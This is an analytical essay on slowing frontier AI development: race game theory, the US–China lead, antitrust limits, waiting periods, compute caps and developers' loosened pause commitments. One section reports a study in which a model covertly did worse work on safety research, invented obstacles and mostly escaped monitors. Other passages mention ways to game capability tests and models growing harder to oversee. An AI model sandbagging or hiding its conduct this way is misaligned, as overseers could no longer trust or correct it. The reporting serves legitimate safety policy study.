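In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer still gains by cheating, so cheating must have consequences. If the other developer discovers it in time and starts racing too, the cheater gets 1 instead of 4. Even a one-in-three chance of discovery would remove the gain (⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 1 = 3). A fine worth 2 units would also remove it, by turning the dilemma into a stag hunt.

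Which of these games describes the AI industry depends largely on how dangerous developers think racing is. With these payoffs, racing against a careful rival stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 25%. Greenblatt's estimate of 40% for an AI takeover is well above that. Someone who puts the danger near zero, as Huang does, would see a prisoner's dilemma. A single developer with that view can lead all the others to race, because it will race whatever they do, and their best reply is to race as well.

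The number of rivals also matters. If a developer has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 59%.

All this assumes that when one developer races, another does better by racing too than by being careful. Critics of the AI companies can dispute that. If two racing companies would cut so many corners that both ended up below 0, each should be careful even when the other is not.

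### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Teams also have some degree of enmity, which is how much they mind losing. It ranges from none, where a team is as happy to see a rival win safely as to win itself, to full, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

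"Racing to the Precipice" finds that the danger of an AI disaster generally grows with the number of teams racing to build AI and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

Suppose three teams with full enmity know that their capabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The leader sets its safety level at only 0.2, equal to its lead, because at any higher level the runner-up could win by taking fewer precautions. This leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity were half as strong, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.4, because the runner-up would have less to gain from taking extra risks to overtake it.

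What happens when one team quits depends on which team it is:

| Team that quits | Lead of the front-runner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 80% |
| The leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| The runner-up | 0.3 | 70% |
| The team in third place | 0.2 | 80% |

In this example, Anthropic's objection to stopping is right for a leader but not for the company just behind it, because that company's leaving would let the leader be more careful. For the leader, using its whole lead to work on safety is better than leaving.

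Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualified the result about information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, the team that is slightly ahead does not always win. Teams cut corners when they learn that they are close, but have less reason to when they learn that they are far apart. Knowing more about rivals is therefore most dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

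This is a reason for some caution about the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, which help each company judge how close the other is. It doesn't count against verification, which tells a developer about its rival's behaviour, specifically whether the rival is keeping a promise. Neither model shows that this kind of knowledge adds to the danger.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

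Even if stopping alone would change nothing, continuing might still be wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this question in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons admits that the world would be better if nobody did this work, but says that someone equally good at it would otherwise take the job. Glover also considered the argument that Britain might as well sell arms to South Africa because France would otherwise.

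Glover accepted that refusing does not prevent the harm if someone else really would do the same thing with the same results. But he warned that people who use this as an excuse often overlook side effects. Refusing can encourage others to refuse, and taking part can make it easier for others to join in.

Glover also described a case in which the reasoning plainly fails. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers can't notice the difference any single bandit makes, but they are left with nothing to eat. He concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, however small the effect on any one villager.

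Derek Parfit extended this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to cases where one person's act makes no difference. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

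The same can be true of AI developers. If five companies each continue because the other four would, each may be right that stopping alone would not prevent the danger, but together they still create it. Felstead notes that each company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, though that belief cannot be true of all of them.

Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that an act that probably changes nothing may still matter because it has a small chance of changing a great deal. Suppose a company adds three percentage points to the risk of human extinction, and there is a 90% chance that a replacement would add just as much if the company left. The company's expected contribution is then 0.3 percentage points, or 24 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

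"Someone else would do it anyway" is a good excuse when a replacement is nearly certain, would arrive just as soon and would do at least as much harm. It is strongest for someone whose departure could not influence the others, and much weaker for a leading developer, whose choices affect what investors, governments and rivals do. When the replacements all rely on the same excuse, they still share the responsibility. Each company is then obliged to help create the conditions in which all of them could stop, for example by supporting inspections and laws that would bind it too. It is not obliged to stop alone, which might achieve little.

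### The American lead over China

Amodei rejects a pause partly because, in his words, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Even if every American company agreed to slow down, Chinese developers could continue.

Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes the gap as several months or more. The gap in unreleased models could be wider or narrower, since companies on both sides may hold some back.

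The American advantage in chips is much larger. The Decoder reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that the chips made by China's Huawei would have 4% of the total computing capacity of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This understates China's computing capacity, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia's chips, some of which they smuggle in and others they use through data centres abroad.

Anthropic also cites distillation as a reason Chinese models are close to American ones in ability. Chinese developers have used thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models to reproduce those abilities. A spy who stole a model's weights could run the model without training a copy, and stolen research methods could help with every later model.

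#### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions, wherever those companies are located.

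Anthropic benefits when its competitors have fewer chips, so its testimony needs support from other sources. Brookings provides some, since it also finds that Chinese developers lack computing power, partly because of the controls and partly because they have less money. If controls keep China further behind, American companies can be more careful with less risk of losing their lead. But controls can also increase enmity, which makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and they may make China less willing to negotiate.

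#### How much time the lead could buy

Slowing AI development in the United States might slow it in China too. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. *America First*, an essay on pacing, makes a similar argument about models that anyone can download, but describes the argument as speculative.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 18 months. In that time, American developers have made nine months' worth of progress, so slowing down has gained them nine extra months. A complete halt would gain the same nine months, but China would catch up in nine months instead of 18.

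If half of China's progress comes from copying American work, China slows to three-quarters of its normal speed. It then catches up after 36 months, and American developers gain 18 extra months. In general, the extra time they gain before China catches up is the lead divided by (1 − d), where d is the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress.

| American lead | No dependence | Half of progress depends on the US | Three-quarters depends on the US |
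|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much Chinese companies depend on other developers' research. That dependence would probably fall during a long slowdown as Chinese companies did more of their own research.

Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing could provide the extra year or two he wants without sacrificing the American lead. A year or two looks possible from the table, but only if the United States uses up its entire lead. To keep some of it, the United States would need better security, tighter export controls or China's agreement to slow down as well. Amodei's plan includes all three to some degree, although he would seek agreement with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

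Lifland does not believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. He expects a much longer slowdown to be necessary, so he wants an international deal. If researchers needed ten years, a 12-month lead would be enough only if 90% of Chinese progress depended on American work. Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree more about how long alignment will take than about how far behind China is.

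Some people use the competition with China to argue against any restraint. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used fear of China to promote policies ranging from military partnerships to weaker regulation. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The argument could still be right even though it serves the companies' interests. But if American companies race ahead without securing their models, they may help China more than they would by moving more slowly.

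### What governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page accord calls for four layers of protection:

- Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
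- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. It does acknowledge that governments might eventually turn its measures into law.

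The accord could make each company's safety practices better, but it does little to stop a race. It sets no limit on how fast companies may improve their models and no penalty for breaking their promises. Auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so rivals may never learn what they find.

The United States and China had taken a smaller step a few days earlier, during Xi Jinping's state visit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for serious incidents. Nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also mentions the channel and a further round of talks in November.

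US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the AI safety channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. The channel is meant to help the two countries defuse serious incidents, and Berkowitz notes that some compare it to the Cold War "red telephone". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence.

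These contacts could prevent an AI accident from becoming a military crisis, but they do not slow either country down. Anthropic thinks a credible pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and a way for each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The United States and the Soviet Union verified a ban on a class of missiles, but Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

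The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls this an "extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argues that the race cannot slow down. Carlsmith is less pessimistic because frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control. Research on better methods, however, is harder to monitor. As those methods improve, any chips outside an agreement's control become more dangerous, so an agreement that works at first may weaken over time.

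### Antitrust limits on a joint pause

Even for companies within the United States, antitrust law makes it risky to agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output, and Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one of these.

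A safety motive might not protect an agreement among developers from antitrust law. A professional association once banned its engineers from competing on price, arguing that cheaper work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and possible triple damages.

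The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause, more if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the most if the companies make a formal agreement with each other. The firm commitments, checks and penalties that would make the scheme work would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

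Developers can lawfully pause alone, but they say that achieves little, and they could face a lawsuit for pausing together. Conditional commitments raise a similar problem, because "we will slow down if you do" sounds like an offer to pause together.

Four subscribers to AI services made almost exactly that argument in an antitrust suit filed on 18 September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for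 several weeks. The subscribers present these statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. According to the Associated Press, they do not object to any company deciding on its own to slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing more capable models, and they have a reasonable defence. Executives can agree in public that an industry should slow down without agreeing to slow their own companies.

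Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in a personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, beyond the narrow waiver Amodei described. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

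The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an antitrust lawyer's analysis, argues that they already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. For example, sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour does not limit anyone's output. But pacing requires companies to promise to delay their next models, which does limit output.

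Felstead suggests that the government could issue guidance on when courts would fully consider the case for a joint pause instead of condemning it automatically. The cleaner solution would be for Congress to require every frontier developer to stop at set capability thresholds. The antitrust problem would then largely disappear, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Felstead considers a mandate from Congress the least likely solution in the near term. Amodei's proposed federal speed limit would work the same way, and American developers would also not have to trust each other's promises.

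## Whether slowing down would make AI safer

A federal limit on the pace of AI development would make AI safer only if people used the extra time well. The value of a slowdown depends on how long it delays dangerous AI and what researchers, companies and governments can do in the meantime.

### Why Amodei wants time now but not in 2023

Amodei rejects the idea of a pause in 2023 because that year's models would have given researchers little to study. Those models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong otherwise, so he now values an extra year or two highly.

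Amodei is right that some experiments had to wait for stronger models. Nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how a thousand agents organise an attack, because it was too weak to take part in one. But he also says that slower progress would give the public longer to debate how society should use AI, and that was just as true in 2023. Governments could have spent the following three years writing laws, learning to track chips and talking to China, none of which requires a powerful model.

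His argument also implies that, if models become more useful to study as they get stronger, it will always seem better to slow down a little later. Even Westover, who wants to slow down immediately, concedes that AI might soon be good enough to help companies secure their own systems, so a company might do better to build that AI first and then stop. But it is hard to know when to stop waiting, because the most informative models are also the most dangerous to have built.

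### Waiting periods

Politicians and developers use the word "pacing" for measures that work very differently. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts them into three kinds. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates stop a developer from going further until it passes them, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht would combine all three in sequence. If nobody works out the details beforehand, Leicht expects frightened politicians to choose something blunt, such as shutting down one or two companies.

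Amodei's fourth principle for legislation is a speed limit. A developer that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. As Lifland quotes him, Amodei doesn't object to using models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, but thinks no company should attempt full recursive self-improvement. He intends the wait to separate these two uses.

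Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. In *AI*, an issue of a technology newsletter, Parekh (2026) notes that the company's safety and security staff may use the new model during those 14 days. This gives them a short head start on the people trying to make models more capable.

To enforce a waiting period, an outsider has to know when it began. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. The wait starts when the auditor receives it. Until the wait ends, staff may use that version only for safety testing, although they can keep training the model. The minimum wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise when many agents work together, take a long time to appear.

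The fingerprint identifies the model but not what staff did with it, so the auditor would also need records of its use. Even with good records, a developer could describe capabilities research as safety research. The two often overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

A developer could also improve its models in many small steps and claim that no single step was significant. To prevent this, annawang proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait. If five small improvements together made a model substantially better than that one, the wait would apply. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

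### Caps on computing power

A cap on computing power limits how much of it a developer can use to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) apply the cap to training, experiments and data preparation, and to the use of existing models to help with any of these. They also apply it to work that improves both capabilities and safety, which makes it harder to disguise capabilities work as safety work.

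Under their proposal, a company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it and how long it took. It would convert the hours into a common unit, because some chips are faster than others. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

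Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. Under a 15% cap, it would have to cut capabilities research to less than a quarter of its former size. It could use the freed chips to serve more customers or do more safety research, so it would lose much less than if it had to switch them off.

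Leicht thinks limits of this kind are fairly easy to game. A company could hide some of its chips or mislabel what they are doing. It could also save its customers' conversations with a model and train the next model on them, so Larsen and Dean count that part of customer service towards the cap. The two admit they cannot define capabilities research precisely.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a plan that avoids some of the sorting of safety work from other research. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so if a company used that share to develop a better training method, its rivals could read about it.

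Some researchers hope to check compliance through the hardware, by restricting the connections between servers. In ordinary training, servers constantly exchange large amounts of data, while servers answering customers mostly send and receive text, so the restrictions should slow training without affecting customers. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, because reinforcement learning needs little communication between servers and much of it can continue under the restrictions.

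A cap set as a percentage also loosens as a company buys more chips. If a company's computing power tripled every year, 15% of it after about 16 months would equal 64% of what the company had at the start. Westover suggests a limit that avoids this problem, such as 10% of what companies were spending on computing at the end of 2026.

### Delaying a training run

Anthropic's six-week delay restricts much less. The company postponed pretraining one model, from November to January at the earliest, and continued its other research. An outsider with access to the company's logs could verify the delay fairly easily, because pretraining a frontier model occupies a huge number of chips for a long time. But a company that wanted to keep up its pace could comply fully with such a delay and use the chips for more experiments or for further reinforcement learning on an existing model.

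*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", given how close the race between American developers is. That fairly describes what Anthropic risks by waiting, but it gives little indication of how much later dangerous AI will arrive, since Anthropic could fall behind without its competitors slowing down.

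### Blocks at capability thresholds

Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. Testers would establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Someone would then have to judge, probably from a safety case, whether its safeguards were good enough.

A developer could evade the block by making a model look weaker than it is. It could give the testers a version without the best tools, or stop training just below the threshold and improve the model after the test. It could also divide the work among several specialised models, none of which crosses the threshold alone.

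Nobody can say in advance how much time this principle would gain. If safety research kept up with capabilities, there would be no delay, and if it stalled, the delay could last decades. The principle's great attraction is that the delay depends on research progress, whereas a waiting period ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned anything. Amodei thinks the principle is more promising than a cap on computing power, while Lifland thinks the cap is more promising.

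Westover mainly fears that such blocks would come too late, but also sees some risk that auditors would hold models back for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary build it first. A promise to stop later is also harder for other countries to believe than a slowdown that has already begun and requires sacrifice.

The strictness of the block would depend on how much risk the government accepted. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule limiting a company to less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²).

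### How much time each measure would gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of three of these measures, using its own model of how AI speeds up AI research.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
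| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods during it, so a model that starts training in January should turn out better than one that started in November. But the company loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers. If that model would have made research 10% faster than the current one does, they would lose about four days' work by going without it for 42 days, and the better training run would recover some of that. Even if the true delay were twice the estimate, it would be less than a week.

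A waiting period works differently because it applies to every new model. Staff might, for example, always have to use a model at least 60 days old. While AI improves slowly, that hardly matters, because the older model is almost as good. If AI began to make a year's progress every month, a 60-day-old model would be two years behind by the old standard, which would be a serious handicap. The wait therefore slows development most when development is fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which engineers lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the reaction.

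The same model gives similar results over a longer period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used it to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days if all work stopped during each one. The modelled delay is less than half of that because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

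#### How far to trust the estimates

These figures are much less certain than they look. Lifland's estimates for the waiting periods are medians from very wide ranges. He assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only significantly better models, so it would probably gain less. The estimates for the 14-day wait depend on it staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but a voluntary experiment by one company may not last that long.

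Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate. They assume the cap starts in January 2027, though no government had announced one by the end of November. They say they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check. If that model overstates how much AI will speed up research, it also overstates the benefit of a waiting period. Some evidence suggests that this speedup is already large. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

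The ranking of the measures is easier to believe than the estimates themselves. Restricting all capabilities research should gain more time than restricting which models can help with it, and both should gain more than delaying one training run. Of the measures with an estimate, only the cap on computing power comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and he prefers other measures. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. An agency could lengthen the wait, and Westover suggests six months, but Amodei has proposed only that an agency have the power to do so.

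### Whether more time would improve alignment

Delaying dangerous AI by a year makes people safer if researchers solve alignment during that year. Suppose alignment needs between 0 and 10 more years of work, with every length equally likely, and dangerous AI will arrive in three years. Researchers then have a 30% chance of finishing in time, and a one-year delay raises it to 40%. If alignment might need up to 50 years, the same delay raises the chance only from 6% to 8%.

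Even the smaller gain could justify a one-year delay. If unaligned AI would cause extinction half the time, raising the chance of solving alignment by two percentage points lowers the risk of extinction by one point. On the earlier figures for lives lost to delay, a one-year delay saves lives on average if it lowers the risk by 0.75 points, and a smaller reduction may be enough. But this assumes that researchers make steady progress, and the 2026 evidence for that is mixed.

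#### Training that carries over

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) report some of the most encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested whether good behaviour learned in one setting would carry over to another, using older Claude models at Anthropic. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, it almost never misbehaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

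They also tried the obvious approach of training a model on cases that closely resembled the test. The model then scored better on that test but did no better in separate audits. A developer in a hurry could easily mistake the better score for evidence that the problem had gone away.

This is the kind of research Amodei has in mind. It needed models capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways, and it produced a practical lesson about which training to use. But one test of fictional dilemmas is very different from a swarm of agents with real internet access. In December 2026, seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

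The two findings are compatible. Researchers have found some training that carries over, but they do not yet have a method that reliably does. More time would let them run more such experiments, although nobody knows how many they need.

#### AI that does worse work on safety

Developers hope that AI will do much of this research for them, so an extra year could yield far more than a year of human work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, provides evidence against relying on that. After staff noticed that the GPT-6 Astra model sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the capabilities tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed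 essentially no gap.

If the same gap held for all of Astra's research, a year of its safety work would achieve about as much as seven and a half months at full effort. This is a rough estimate because completing graded items is not the same as making discoveries. Astra did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This secrecy is more worrying than the lost output, because researchers who didn't know about the worse work might conclude that a promising method had failed and drop it.

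OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. So the model was not simply trying to prevent people from controlling it. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning and OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it cannot be sure the next model will be better.

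The result also complicates Anthropic's waiting period. Letting safety researchers use a new model before anyone else makes sense if the model performs as well as it can on their tasks. If it behaves as Astra did, they will first have to find out whether they can trust its work, and 14 days may not be enough.

#### Slowing down to keep oversight working

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If oversight gets worse as models improve, extra time becomes more valuable, because slowing that improvement keeps present methods useful for longer, even before anyone invents better ones. But the extra time also becomes harder to use, because researchers who depend on those methods to check their results can rely on them only for a limited time.

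Safety research has to advance faster than models get harder to understand. A slowdown helps if it slows capabilities more than it slows safety research. A cap on computing power for capabilities research does this directly, since companies can move the chips to safety work. A general halt that drove away investors and researchers might slow both equally.

### Other uses of the time

Some uses of extra time depend much less on a scientific breakthrough. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Parekh, the company had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. Fixing known weaknesses is ordinary engineering, and a company with more time can fix more of them. The count doesn't measure how many of the issues were serious,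 but this work can start at once and makes models harder to steal.

Leicht argues that pacing would help even if governments imposed no new safety requirements on developers. When a new model is good at finding flaws in software, defenders need time to repair them before anyone can download a model that is just as good. Legislators also need time, because passing a bill can take longer than developing the next generation of models. If AI changes a great deal between quarterly reports, regulators who rely on them will always be acting on outdated information.

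Leicht adds that people who want rapid progress have a reason to support this. If AI advances so fast that it frightens politicians, they might take control of the whole industry, which would hold it back much more than a speed limit would.

Larsen and Dean expect even less from alignment research during the year their cap would gain. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement, such as the treaty MIRI has drafted. In their plan, the year is useful mainly because it could lead to a longer slowdown, so most of its value would be lost if the negotiations failed.

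Caps and waiting periods provide only one of the three abilities that Carlsmith considers necessary for safe development, the ability to hold development back. A company that slowed down for a year and spent the time on new products would gain very little safety. That is a good reason to require safety work along with the delay, as Lifland and colleagues do with their 25% minimum.

### The stored computing power objection

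A slowdown might also make the eventual danger worse by creating the overhang that Carlsmith warns of. Suppose developers stopped training larger models for two years but kept buying chips, so that their computing power tripled each year. When the halt ended, they could train a model with nine times as much computing power and two years' worth of better methods. AI could then make two years' progress in a few months, and researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between.

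annawang takes a version of this objection seriously and would let developers train their next model during the waiting period, because delaying the training would create what annawang calls an "algorithmic overhang". Leicht rejects a full pause for a similar reason and thinks that stopping and then resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. The six-week delay is a small example of the effect, since the better methods found in the meantime are one reason it gains only a few days.

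A supporter of slowing down can reply that the chips would exist anyway, and that without a halt developers would use them as they arrived and reach the same capabilities sooner. AI would advance more abruptly after a halt, but on any given date it should be no more capable than it would have been without one. The real drawback is the lost experience with intermediate models. Whether a halt is still worthwhile depends on how much people learn during it from the models they already have, which according to Amodei is a great deal.

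Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by ending the slowdown in steps. If a company went straight from a 15% cap back to using 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, the computing power for that research would more than quadruple. Raising the cap by five percentage points every six months would spread the change over about five years. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government regularly measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the limits to match.

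This works only if the slowdown ends as planned. If a new government repealed the law, or a rival country broke an agreement, developers might return to full speed at once. A cap on computing power is particularly vulnerable to this because chips would remain profitable, so companies would keep buying more to serve customers and could quickly switch them back to research. A waiting period leaves much less room for a sudden jump, since developers keep training new models throughout and their staff are never more than a few months behind.

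## Whether the developers' promises bind them

Congress has not passed a law limiting the pace of AI development, so any slowdown in the United States depends mostly on what developers choose to do. Developers have made promises about slowing down since 2018 and have loosened several of them as competition grew.

### Three promises and how they changed

#### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI was a small nonprofit when it published its charter in April 2018. It feared that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that this would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

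The clause is very hard to break, because OpenAI did not specify who would judge whether a rival was careful enough or close enough. Clark's forecast of a better-than-even chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 is near the suggested trigger, but it covers the whole field. OpenAI could say that no single rival is that close, or that none is safe enough to deserve help. OpenAI came closest to joining forces with Anthropic in November 2023, when its board had just dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger, Reuters reported at the time. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days.

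Under its charter, OpenAI would have given way to one careful rival. Constantin reports that the company's proposal of November 2026 instead asks all its rivals to accept the same limits.

#### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe.

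Anthropic then widened the exceptions. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little risk. To do so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights from its most sophisticated insiders.

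In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to a news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). It added that careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic replaced its hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and promised to grade its own progress towards them.

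Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have given this reason then. It later stood to lose more by keeping the promise. A promise to stop matters only when a company would lose a lot by stopping, which is also when it can say that its rivals would gain.

Anthropic keeps some promises that cost it money. At the time of the revision, it was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. But refusing a customer's request doesn't slow a company's research the way pausing training does.

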